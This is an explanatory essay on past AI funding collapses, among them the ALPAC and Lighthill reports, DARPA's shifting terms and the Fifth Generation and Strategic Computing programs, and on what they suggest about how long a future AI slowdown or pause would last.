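# What past AI funding collapses reveal about the durability of a future slowdown

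## What is an AI funding collapse, and what would make a slowdown last?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. Research under that name began in the mid-1950s. Since then, governments and companies have several times withdrawn much of their funding, sometimes from a single line of work and, in the late 1980s, from most of the field.

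An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply and stay low. A *funding contraction* is any fall in the money spent on AI, whether or not research activity also falls. A contraction may last only a year, or may affect one laboratory while others grow.

Definitions of an AI winter differ. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines one as a drop of at least half in annual global investment in AI. That is easy to check, but it covers only the size of the drop, so a crash that reversed itself within eighteen months would qualify. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes a winter by what researchers notice: grants become scarce, industry stops investing, companies shut down pilot projects, and people writing proposals avoid the term AI. The last sign makes winters hard to measure, because some of the work carries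 on under another name.

### Who paid, and for what

The first funding for AI was small and private. The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which is usually considered the start of the field. Large sums came after 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research arm of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency, which became DARPA in the early 1970s, supplied most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), AI received roughly a third of the funding for a computing project with a budget of $2.3 million a year, with few specific objectives attached.

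In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, supported AI on a smaller scale. The most important laboratory was Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh explains why depending on so few funders made the field fragile. A handful of well-connected laboratories did much of the early work, they needed large, expensive computers, and for decades little of what they produced had enough commercial promise to attract other sponsors.

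Three approaches to AI recur in this history. Symbolic AI, dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s, uses programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules of logic. An early example, the Logic Theorist of 1956, proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*.

A neural network is a model made of simple connected units, and it learns from data by adjusting the strength of the connections. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an early one, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s. It passed the image from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs fitted the sample data. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of networks with a single layer of weights, and by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from the AI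 textbooks.

Expert systems were the commercial offshoot of the symbolic approach. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, such as a physician, wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, and loaded the rules into a general program that chained them together to reach a conclusion. When the program got a test case wrong, the engineer traced the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the expert what to change. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections with around 600 such rules and, according to Defense Media Network, was right on 69 percent of a set of test cases. XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, began with 480 rules. The company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and such claims attracted investors.

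### Where the phrase "AI winter" comes from

The earliest well-known record of the phrase "AI winter" is a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. The field was booming at the time of the panel. DARPA had announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, billion-dollar program, and Japan's government had its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the session by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years.

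McDermott then sketched a worst case, set five years ahead. Strategic Computing collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to roll. The Fifth Generation fails, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every startup fails. Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest. In the backlash that follows, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott reported that some people were already calling this condition the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott did not think the scenario, or a milder version, was very likely.

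The panel disagreed about whether and how disappointment would reduce AI funding. Roger Schank, also of Yale, dismissed the press as "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried about large companies, which he said were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to underperform and company presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointment would reduce funding. He thought customers who had expected too much would learn what the technology could do and would keep paying as long as some systems proved useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among expert-system and hardware firms but thought government would sustain its funding.

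The order of events in Drew McDermott's scenario was close to what happened. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, slightly overstates the match when it says that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as McDermott had described. The National Research Council names expert-system firms that came through well, including Gensym, and the American government kept funding AI. McDermott described how a winter would arrive but did not say how long it would last.

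### The episodes usually counted

- **1966:** ALPAC, a US government advisory committee, reports unfavourably on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up.
- **1973 to 1976:** British support for AI falls after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill, while DARPA demands military relevance and ends its speech-understanding program.
- **1987 onwards:** the market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations that ran AI's main programming language, collapses, expert-system firms fail, and DARPA turns its computing money elsewhere.

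Historians dispute whether the middle episode was a collapse. Senator, like most popular accounts, counts it as the first AI winter. Haigh argues that a few elite laboratories suffered while the research community as a whole kept growing. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) collects conflicting histories, including one by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

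Nobody disputes that the third episode happened, but sources disagree about how long it lasted. *The prospect of an AI winter* dates its end to 1993 and Senator to the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades. Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts.

### Five things that can fall

*Durability* is how long a slowdown lasts before spending, staff and technical progress return to their earlier level or path. For example, if spending had been growing by 20 percent a year, a budget that regains its old peak after five years has recovered its level but is only about 40 percent of what it would have been on the old path. Durability therefore needs separate definitions for spending, staff and technical progress.

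| Measure | What to count | The slowdown is over when |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yearly public and private spending on AI, after inflation | spending regains its former peak |
| People | Working researchers, and newcomers entering each year | both numbers are back |
| Publications | Papers and conference attendance | output regains its peak, including work under other names |
| Compute | The amount of calculation available for AI work | supply is back on its earlier growth path |
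| Capabilities | The best result on a fixed task | the best result stands where the earlier trend would have put it |

The first three are measured against a fixed level. Compute and capabilities have to be measured against a projected path because they seldom fall outright. Published methods remain available and computers that have become cheaper stay that way, so progress slows rather than reverses. For capabilities, durability is therefore the length of the delay relative to the trend they would otherwise have followed, which can only be estimated.

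Even funding, which looks like the simplest of the five, depends on what is labeled AI research. The National Research Council gives US federal spending on AI research with and without Strategic Computing. Between 1987 and 1988, spending fell from $165 million to $159 million without the program, but rose from $257 million to $274 million with it. An analyst could therefore see either the start of a contraction or another year of growth.

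The other measures diverged after 1987. Investors stopped funding startups almost at once, but Haigh has seen no evidence that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. A head count would not show this at first, because a field can keep its senior people for a decade while training too few successors.

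The slump looks longest when measured by conference attendance, which peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. But some of this apparent slump was relabelling. Neural network researchers were presenting their work as machine learning or pattern recognition, and IBM did not consider its successful speech-recognition group to be doing AI.

That group's work also shows how compute can grow through a winter. In 1984 IBM's system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could transcribe continuous speech. Demand from the whole computer industry had lowered the price of processing power and storage, and speech researchers benefited without needing AI funders to pay for it. The same trend hurt makers of Lisp machines, as cheaper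 general-purpose workstations overtook their products.

AI funding can fall sharply while capabilities keep improving, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on machine translation, and the best program gains 6 points a year on a fixed test. Faster computers, which other industries pay for, contribute 4 of those points, and new methods from the funded laboratories contribute 2. After a hostile report, the government cuts the budget to $40 million a year for ten years. Startups close and the number of papers halves. The gain from new methods also halves, to 1 point a year, a smaller drop than the budget's because the best groups keep their grants and professors go on working. If computers keep improving at the same rate, the program still gains 5 points a year.

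The program now gains 5 points a year. After ten years it has gained 50 points, a score it would have reached after eight years and four months on the old path. By the measure of money the slowdown has lasted ten years; in capabilities it has cost twenty months. In general the delay is

*delay = s × f × T*

where *s* is the share of progress that depends on the withdrawn money, *f* is the fraction by which the cut reduces that contribution, and *T* is the length of the cut in years. Here that is 1/3 × 1/2 × 10, or about 1.7 years. When the money comes back the delay remains, unless progress then runs faster than before.

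The result depends on *s*. If the same funders had also been buying the computers, *s* might be 0.9, and the same cut could cause a delay of four and a half years or more. The formula simplifies by adding the contributions of hardware and methods separately, even though new methods are often what makes more hardware useful. Estimating *s* for a real field is hard, and much of the disagreement over whether past winters slowed the technology is in effect a disagreement about how large *s* is.

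### A slowdown that happens and a slowdown that someone chooses

In all the episodes above, funders withdrew money. A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt to some kind of AI development, voluntary or enforced. A *moratorium* is a pause set as a formal rule by a government, a profession or a treaty.

Officials made deliberate decisions in the funding collapses too, so the boundary between a collapse and a pause needs some care. Haigh writes that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify ending funding for Michie's laboratory. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave the apparently independent author a preliminary steer. But the council was choosing how to spend its own money. It did not want to stop the development of machine intelligence, which is the purpose of a pause, and it did not restrict anyone who could find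 another sponsor.

Funding collapses and pauses last, and end, for different reasons. A funding collapse needs no enforcement because investors have given up on the technology, and it ends when some funder, anywhere, decides that the work is worth paying for again. A pause restrains people who still have the money, staff and machines to continue and who may badly want to. It lasts as long as they agree to it or somebody can compel them, and it can end in a day. It also leaves the laboratories intact, whereas a long collapse breaks up teams that take years to rebuild. However, the designers of a pause can aim it at one kind of development and leave the rest alone, while a funding collapse stops whatever work depended on the funders who withdrew.

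Funding collapses are direct evidence about how long funding stays low after it is cut, but only indirect evidence about pauses. Their lessons apply to pauses where the two share a mechanism, such as trained people leaving, or work moving to another country or continuing under another name. There are only three episodes to study, one of them disputed, so any pattern will be tentative. The aim is to identify which features make a slowdown last. The candidates are the number of independent funders, how much of the progress their money was paying for, whether newcomers keep entering the field, and whether anyone elsewhere has a reason to carry on.

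## Why did governments cut AI funding between 1966 and 1976, and did the field shrink?

Between 1966 and 1976, American agencies stopped funding most machine translation research, Britain's Science Research Council cut its support for AI, and DARPA ended its open-ended grants and dropped a large speech program. The three cuts had different causes, and funding took between eight and about twenty years to return.

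### Machine translation in the United States

By April 1964, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency had been funding research on translation by computer for about a decade. That month, their joint coordinating group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the research, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chair. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the members included linguists, a psychologist, an AI researcher and two people who had left machine translation after losing faith in its progress. No member was still working on machine translation, although several active researchers gave evidence.

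ALPAC set out two grounds for public funding. An agency could support a field because it was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or because it clearly promised early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. The committee judged machine translation only on the second ground. Much of its inquiry therefore concerned the market for English translations of Russian documents, which it found well supplied. The government had no vacant translator posts, and the Joint Publications Research Service, which translated for government agencies, used about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The committee also cited studies in which people learned to read Russian documents in 200 hours or less.

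Slowness was one argument against machine translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division took 109 days to deliver a document using its machine translation system, compared with at least 65 days using outside contractors. Most of the delay came from producing the finished document and from postediting, in which a person corrects the computer's output.

The cost comparison included readers' time. An uncorrected machine translation saves the translator's fee once, but every reader takes longer to understand it. If machine translation saves *c* and each reader's extra time is worth *r*, human translation becomes cheaper once there are more than *c/r* readers. ALPAC assumed that uncorrected output took twice as long to read, and put the threshold at about 20 readers. Machine translation was therefore cheaper for documents with few readers, but ALPAC complained elsewhere that agencies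 were translating a good deal that hardly anyone read, and it proposed translating less.

John Carroll, the committee's psychologist, ran an experiment on the quality of human and machine translations. ALPAC concluded from it that machine output was mostly decipherable but sometimes misleading or wrong, and painful to read. It also printed samples from four then-current systems beside sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration, and said the older ones read better. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was built for a restricted set of sentences, whereas the newer systems were translating general scientific text without preparation, and two of them were still prototypes. ALPAC was also selective about postediting machine output. Of 22 translators who tried it, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, six about the same and eight easier, but the committee quoted at length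 one who had saved no time. Even so, Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor and did not justify what the agencies were spending.

The amount spent on machine translation is less certain than most accounts suggest. ALPAC gave a total of about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins found in the committee's own appendix that this included work outside the United States, a linguistics project with little connection to machine translation, and military grants spent largely on computer equipment. Without these, the total was nearer $12 million or $13 million. According to Roberts (1974), the Defense Department alone allocated nearly $2.5 million in fiscal year 1964.

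ALPAC wanted computer research on language to continue. It recommended funding aids to human translators, and Pierce wrote separately to the president of the National Academy of Sciences asking for NSF support for computational linguistics on a reasonably large scale. Agencies acted only on the committee's negative advice. Slocum (1985) reports that they cancelled most translation projects and also cut the long-term linguistics funding that the committee had wanted to increase. The federal government was supporting five machine translation projects by the fall of 1970, three by 1973, and none by late 1975.

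The ALPAC report was probably not the only cause of the decline. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. The decline therefore began before the report, and some projects continued for up to nine years after it. The report seems to have turned that decline into a near-total withdrawal, though there is no way to test this.

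Estimates of how long the cut lasted depend on which funders are counted. In *Machine Translation*, a concise history, Hutchins says that the ALPAC report ended most research funding for about a decade and that research revived in the 1980s. In his account of the report itself, he says it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. The University of Texas group lost its support in 1975 but found new money in 1977 or 1978, some of it from the German company Siemens. Work in Europe and Japan continued throughout. DARPA was funding machine-assisted translation again by 1991, when it gave a contract to the speech company Dragon Systems.

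Machine translation's poor reputation slowed its recovery, as did the lack of money. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards, researchers kept quiet about their interest in the subject. Slocum explains in *Later Years* that when the Texas center hired him to direct its translation project in January 1979, he was well trained in language processing by computer but knew virtually nothing about machine translation. Students had stopped learning about it. Restarting such research takes more than a new grant, because someone first has to recover what the previous generation knew. Meanwhile, several government agencies kept using the old translation systems because they had no other quick way to get the gist of foreign documents.

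### Britain and the Lighthill report

Britain's cut began with one laboratory, at Edinburgh. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and Edinburgh was pressing it to buy a DEC-10, the American computer that most US AI researchers used. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the council as worried about costs. Relations at Edinburgh were also bad. The AI groups had publicity and research money but did little teaching, which annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. Donald Michie ran big projects in what the sociologist James Fleck called a swashbuckling style.

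Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wrote to James Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was famous for work on fluid flow and had no background in AI. He spent 39 working days on the review and completed it in July 1972. The council published it the next year with replies from other scientists. Agar traces Lighthill's judgement to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. This is compatible with the council's early steer, since a council that wanted a critical report on Edinburgh had reason to choose someone with that belief.

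Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, sorted AI research into three categories.

| Category | Aim | Examples | His judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | Replace people in a specific task | Reading printed characters, inferring chemical structures, assembling products | Respectable progress, less than hoped |
| C, computer studies of the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision, memory and language | Respectable progress, less than hoped |
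| B, "bridge" work, chiefly building robots | Imitate some human abilities and so feed A and C | Hand-eye machines, chess programs, stacking blocks on a table | Deeply discouraging |

Lighthill argued that advanced automation (category A) had more in common with control engineering, and computer-based research on the nervous system (category C) had more in common with psychology and biology, than either had with the other. In his view, only category B, the work meant to bridge the two, made AI a single field, and that work was failing. He expected A and C to merge into their neighboring fields over the next 25 years, while B lost prestige and then funding.

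Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the *combinatorial explosion*, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. If a program faces 30 choices at each step, looking four steps ahead means examining 810,000 sequences, and looking six steps ahead means examining 729 million. A computer 900 times as fast could therefore look only two steps further in the same time. Lighthill concluded that the explosion quickly cancelled the benefit of better computers in theorem proving, and that it would "violently" oppose attempts to extend language programs beyond toy worlds.

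Programs could reduce the search by using *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. If a heuristic narrows the 30 choices to the five best, six steps require only 15,625 sequences. Lighthill objected that people supplied the rules. Chess programs played at the level of a good English club player because human experts had written the formula that evaluated positions. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred chemical structures, worked because its makers had studied the chemistry in great detail. A general-purpose program that could learn such things for itself seemed to him as remote as ever. He admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table, but he did not believe its methods would extend to a much wider subject.

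He also thought it wise to check researchers' forecasts against how earlier ones had turned out. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

The replies published alongside the report were divided. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought AI was scientifically valuable mainly for explaining human thought, and that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research and that A and C could not flourish without it. Michie complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few specialists, especially abroad. Agar also found it ironic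 that Michie's own earlier report to the council, on computing in 1964, had pictured the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, studies of the brain at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them.

John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote the most searching reply. In McCarthy (1974), *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he objected that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific purpose, which was to study the structure of information and of problem solving, whether in machines, animals or people. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player has neurons or transistors. Lighthill had defined a robot as a device that did not seek to replace people in any useful activity, and had then asked what robots contributed to useful activity and to biology. His scheme had no place for researchers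 who thought intelligence worth studying for its own sake.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually used heuristics to reduce it. Nor did he think the need to give a program detailed knowledge was an embarrassment, because representing knowledge in a computer was one of the field's central problems. So he and Lighthill agreed about what existing programs could do, but disagreed about whether a science that had got this far after 25 years deserved general support or should be funded only where it served some other purpose. Technical evidence could not settle that question, so the council had to decide what it wanted from research.

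McCarthy also conceded part of the charge. Under the heading "Did We Deserve It?" he criticized papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how. He admitted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published mistaken predictions of what computers would achieve by certain times, and he asked them to express future hopes more guardedly. He estimated that the field was progressing faster than most social sciences but more slowly than many physical sciences. He also had a £250 bet that chess programs would have improved on amateur play by 1978.

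It is hard to say how much money Britain withdrew. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the council removed his remarks on particular British groups from the published version. The loss of confidence is better documented. According to the overview published with the online edition of the report, it spread through the British academic establishment, including the council itself, and lasted almost a decade. AI research continued, but the next attempt to organize a major program came in September 1982.

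In a November 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the reorganization following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. He had an obvious interest in saying so. A month earlier, Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who had both helped Lighthill with his survey, had recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, so they at least thought it needed rebuilding.

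### DARPA and the demand for military relevance

In the United States, Congress put pressure on AI without targeting it. During the Vietnam War, many Americans objected to the military's influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment to the defense authorization law, passed on 19 November 1969, restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. As a result, some of the department's basic computer science programs moved to the NSF. Haigh's article on the 1970s in Communications of the ACM dates the legislation to 1973, but the National Research Council's date is safer because it comes with the exact day and the public law number.

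ARPA's computing office had previously funded laboratories it trusted, with no formal competition and no commitment to particular results. Lawrence Roberts, who became the office's director in 1969, gave AI its own program, with subprograms and a budget line. This opened the field to questions, because someone had to justify that line every year to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress. Researchers now had to supply interim reports and tangible results. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford mainly lost freedom in their research rather than money, which "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the National Research Council.

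Robotics fared worse. After Lighthill's report, the Defense Department set up a panel, known as the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI work. The panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. George Heilmeier, soon to be DARPA's director, drew on its assessment, and the agency moved funds out of robotics. This hurt SRI, the Californian institute that had built the mobile robot Shakey. Some participants deny that Lighthill influenced American funding, including the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who maintained that the report "didn't affect this country". Haigh finds it unclear how an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused an international collapse. Congress had imposed the relevance rule more than three years before the report appeared, so DARPA would probably have tightened its terms without Lighthill, though perhaps not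 so soon in robotics.

The clearest cancellation was in speech research. Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. John Pierce again chaired the committee and, by Roberts's account, thought computers could not be made to understand speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anybody. His advisers settled for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue the program for another five.

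At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY-I, and the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. Nobody tested the system that SRI and the System Development Corporation built together. HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA had not settled in advance exactly how it would test performance. Some of its managers concluded that the program had failed, and the agency did not fund the follow-on. J.C.R. Licklider, an earlier director of the office, later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good" device. Other observers blamed the short-term targets, which they thought were premature for such a young field.

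DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, eight years after its earlier program ended, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. IBM had continued its own speech research in the meantime. A lack of money alone therefore does not explain the cancellation. The criteria were vague enough that managers and researchers could honestly disagree about whether the same result fulfilled the promise, and DARPA's view prevailed because it controlled the budget.

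### Few funders, few customers and many promises

All three lines of research depended on a few public bodies. Three agencies paid for most machine translation work, and a group representing them commissioned the ALPAC review. In Britain, one council's loss of confidence could affect research across the country. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Where other sponsors existed, the funding gap was shorter or never occurred. Siemens helped restart machine translation research at Texas, IBM continued its speech research, and European and Japanese groups had sponsors that had not sought ALPAC's advice.

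Companies did little to protect AI research from the cuts because the field had little to sell. IBM, the most obvious corporate patron, had become less enthusiastic as early as about 1960, when an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI. The main users of machine translation were the agencies that funded the research. Michie's department launched a university-based company to market its programming language, but the company did not replace the council's grants. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew of it. A product with paying customers would have provided evidence of AI's value that did not depend on a committee's opinion.

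Skeptics could check promises that came with dates. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had written in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organizations in "much less than 25 years". The speech program had a five-year target that specified a vocabulary size. In machine translation, ALPAC could compare the 1954 demonstration with later output to judge what the funding in between had achieved.

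Few funders and promises with deadlines make a cut more likely, but they are not enough to cause one. Computer graphics, computer networks and time-sharing (the use of one computer by many people at once) also depended on ARPA in the 1960s. Haigh observes that researchers in graphics, databases and several other areas also made overly optimistic forecasts, but eventually met or surpassed them. AI's approaches conspicuously failed to deliver what Simon had promised. The comparison suggests that few funders and promises with deadlines make a field easy to cut once results disappoint, but do not cause the disappointing results. The three cases were chosen because funding fell in each, so they cannot show how often a field with the same weaknesses avoids cuts.

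### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh suspects that counts of students, researchers, conference attendance and publications would show AI growing steadily into a profession from 1974 to 1980, the supposed first AI winter. As a first step, he examined two sources.

SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American professional society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. Its membership grew about 23 percent a year between 1973 and 1978, when the field was supposedly in decline, compared with roughly 19 percent a year in the previous four years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, so a general rush into computing does not explain the increase.

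His other source is Google's count of phrases in a large collection of English-language books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period usually described as a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily through 1980. Conference attendance also suggests that the field did not shrink. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, the year after DARPA dropped its speech program.

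Haigh's figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest in AI, but much weaker evidence about how much AI work was being done. Nobody needed a grant or a post in AI to join SIGART, so its membership count could include both curious programmers and professors who had lost their contracts. Its bulletin described part of the American community as a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought that AI might be relevant to them. The figures also come from an American society and reveal little about Britain, where the case for a winter is strongest. Book mentions are weaker evidence still, because hostile books raise the count as much as friendly ones, and several well-known attacks on AI appeared in these years.

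The evidence for a winter has the opposite fault. It comes largely from the few laboratories that had enjoyed ARPA's most generous terms, and Haigh points out that their researchers and graduates were the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Their losses were real. SRI's robotics work suffered, and Carnegie Mellon, SRI and Bolt, Beranek and Newman all lost the expected second half of the speech program. But these cuts affected particular lines of work, and the National Research Council found that money for the three main university centers held up, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse of American AI funding. Funding for machine translation did collapse, but the withdrawal began in the 1960s, before the supposed winter, and many accounts of AI leave it out.

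Yearly spending figures would settle the question, but the National Research Council's table of federal AI funding begins in 1984. The membership figures allow only an estimate of funding per member if total funding had stayed level. American consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so a budget fixed in dollars would have lost about a third of its value. Divided among nearly three times as many SIGART members, it would have provided less than a quarter as much for each in real terms. Not all members were researchers, so the fall in funding per researcher would have been smaller, and it would not have affected everyone equally. Still, a field can grow while money is short, and researchers who remember lean years in the 1970s may be describing competition for grants in a field that was growing faster than its funding.

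## How did fear of Japan bring the money back?

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and reason from stored knowledge. By the end of 1983 the American and British governments had both launched large programs in advanced computing that included AI, American companies had set up a joint laboratory, and the European Community was preparing its own program. Fear of Japan does not explain all of this, because DARPA's computing budget had begun to recover two years before the announcement, and companies had started paying for expert systems.

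### What Japan planned

*The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine extract from their 1983 book, reports that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade and expected companies to match or even double that. On 14 April 1982 the government opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the work. The institute's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about forty researchers, all under 35, from eight electronics companies and two national laboratories.

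The Japanese set out to build computers with many processors working in parallel. The machines would run *logic programs*, which consist of facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions. Researchers in Marseille and London had invented this kind of programming.

Japan had few natural resources, and the project's backers hoped intelligent machines would raise productivity in farming, fishing, services and design. Pride was another reason, as they wanted to show that Japan could originate technology instead of copying it. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* adds that the government meant the project as an international contribution.

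Japan spent less than it had announced. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. The dollar figure looks close to the plan only because it uses a rate of 130 yen to the dollar, when in 1981 a dollar bought about 220. At the 1981 rate, the total is about $245 million, a little over half the government's planned share.

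### Feigenbaum's campaign

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and co-founder of three companies, was the best-known builder of expert systems. He and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, argued that knowledge was replacing land, labor and capital as the source of national wealth, so whichever country first mass-produced reasoning machines would gain an advantage in every industry. They wrote that Japan, Britain and France had plans to do this, but the United States did not.

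Feigenbaum also made the case to Congress, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing". *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that he recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could answer Japan. DARPA had long funded his research. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating and called him "chicken little", but members of Congress took him seriously. The press liked the theme too, and one trade journal ran an article titled *Intelligent supercomputers: the Japanese computer sputnik*.

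The book itself contained reasons for doubt. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited ICOT in August 1982, they found the forty researchers sharing a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals to a distant mainframe. Some came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan and had sent them only under pressure from the ministry. The book presented these conditions as the modest start of a revolution.

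John McCarthy of Stanford, who had answered Lighthill a decade earlier, was less impressed. Reviewing *The Fifth Generation* in 1983, he expected the parallel machines to work but doubted that Japan could shift computing to the intelligent processing of knowledge in ten years. The project needed programs with common sense, his own specialty, but when he asked at ICOT who was working on it, the answer was "no-one". He also noticed that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur their own governments, in language suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive.

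### Strategic Computing in the United States

Robert Kahn became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. DARPA's funding had fallen in real terms from 1970 to 1976 and had not regained its 1970 level. By 1982 Kahn's office had $82 million a year. This part of the recovery began before Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, so the project did not cause it.

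Kahn wanted much more. He thought that microchips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances, and that universities had the people to make them but not the money. In the fall of 1981 he took the idea to Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper did not think the Japanese project was a major threat, and believed its main purpose was to overcome Japan's language barrier through machine translation. But he saw that it could help him get new money for American computer research.

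DARPA's stated reason for the program changed from one draft to the next:

- **September 1982:** Kahn proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years and justified the amount by competition with Japan. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".
- **May 1983:** A second draft named the Soviet Union, instead of Japan, as the rival.
- **October 1983:** The executive summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), named neither country. It argued that American forces needed adaptable computers to hold out against larger armies, and that recent technical advances had made them possible.

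All three versions included requests for money for chips, new kinds of computer and AI. Japan was probably not the main reason for the research, since it was dropped from the argument so easily.

In Congress, however, Japan mattered a great deal. Cooper asked for $50 million to start the program. At a hearing in April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told him that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending a "substantially higher" amount. Cooper and Kahn had come back from Japan convinced that it was far behind and on the wrong technical path, but Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told the historians, adding that he did so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress.

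Cooper was speaking years later and may have exaggerated his own shrewdness. But Battista's remarks date from the time and show that the argument was already persuasive on Capitol Hill. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. DARPA planned to spend $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third. Over the decade to 1993, the program added about $1 billion to DARPA's computer research.

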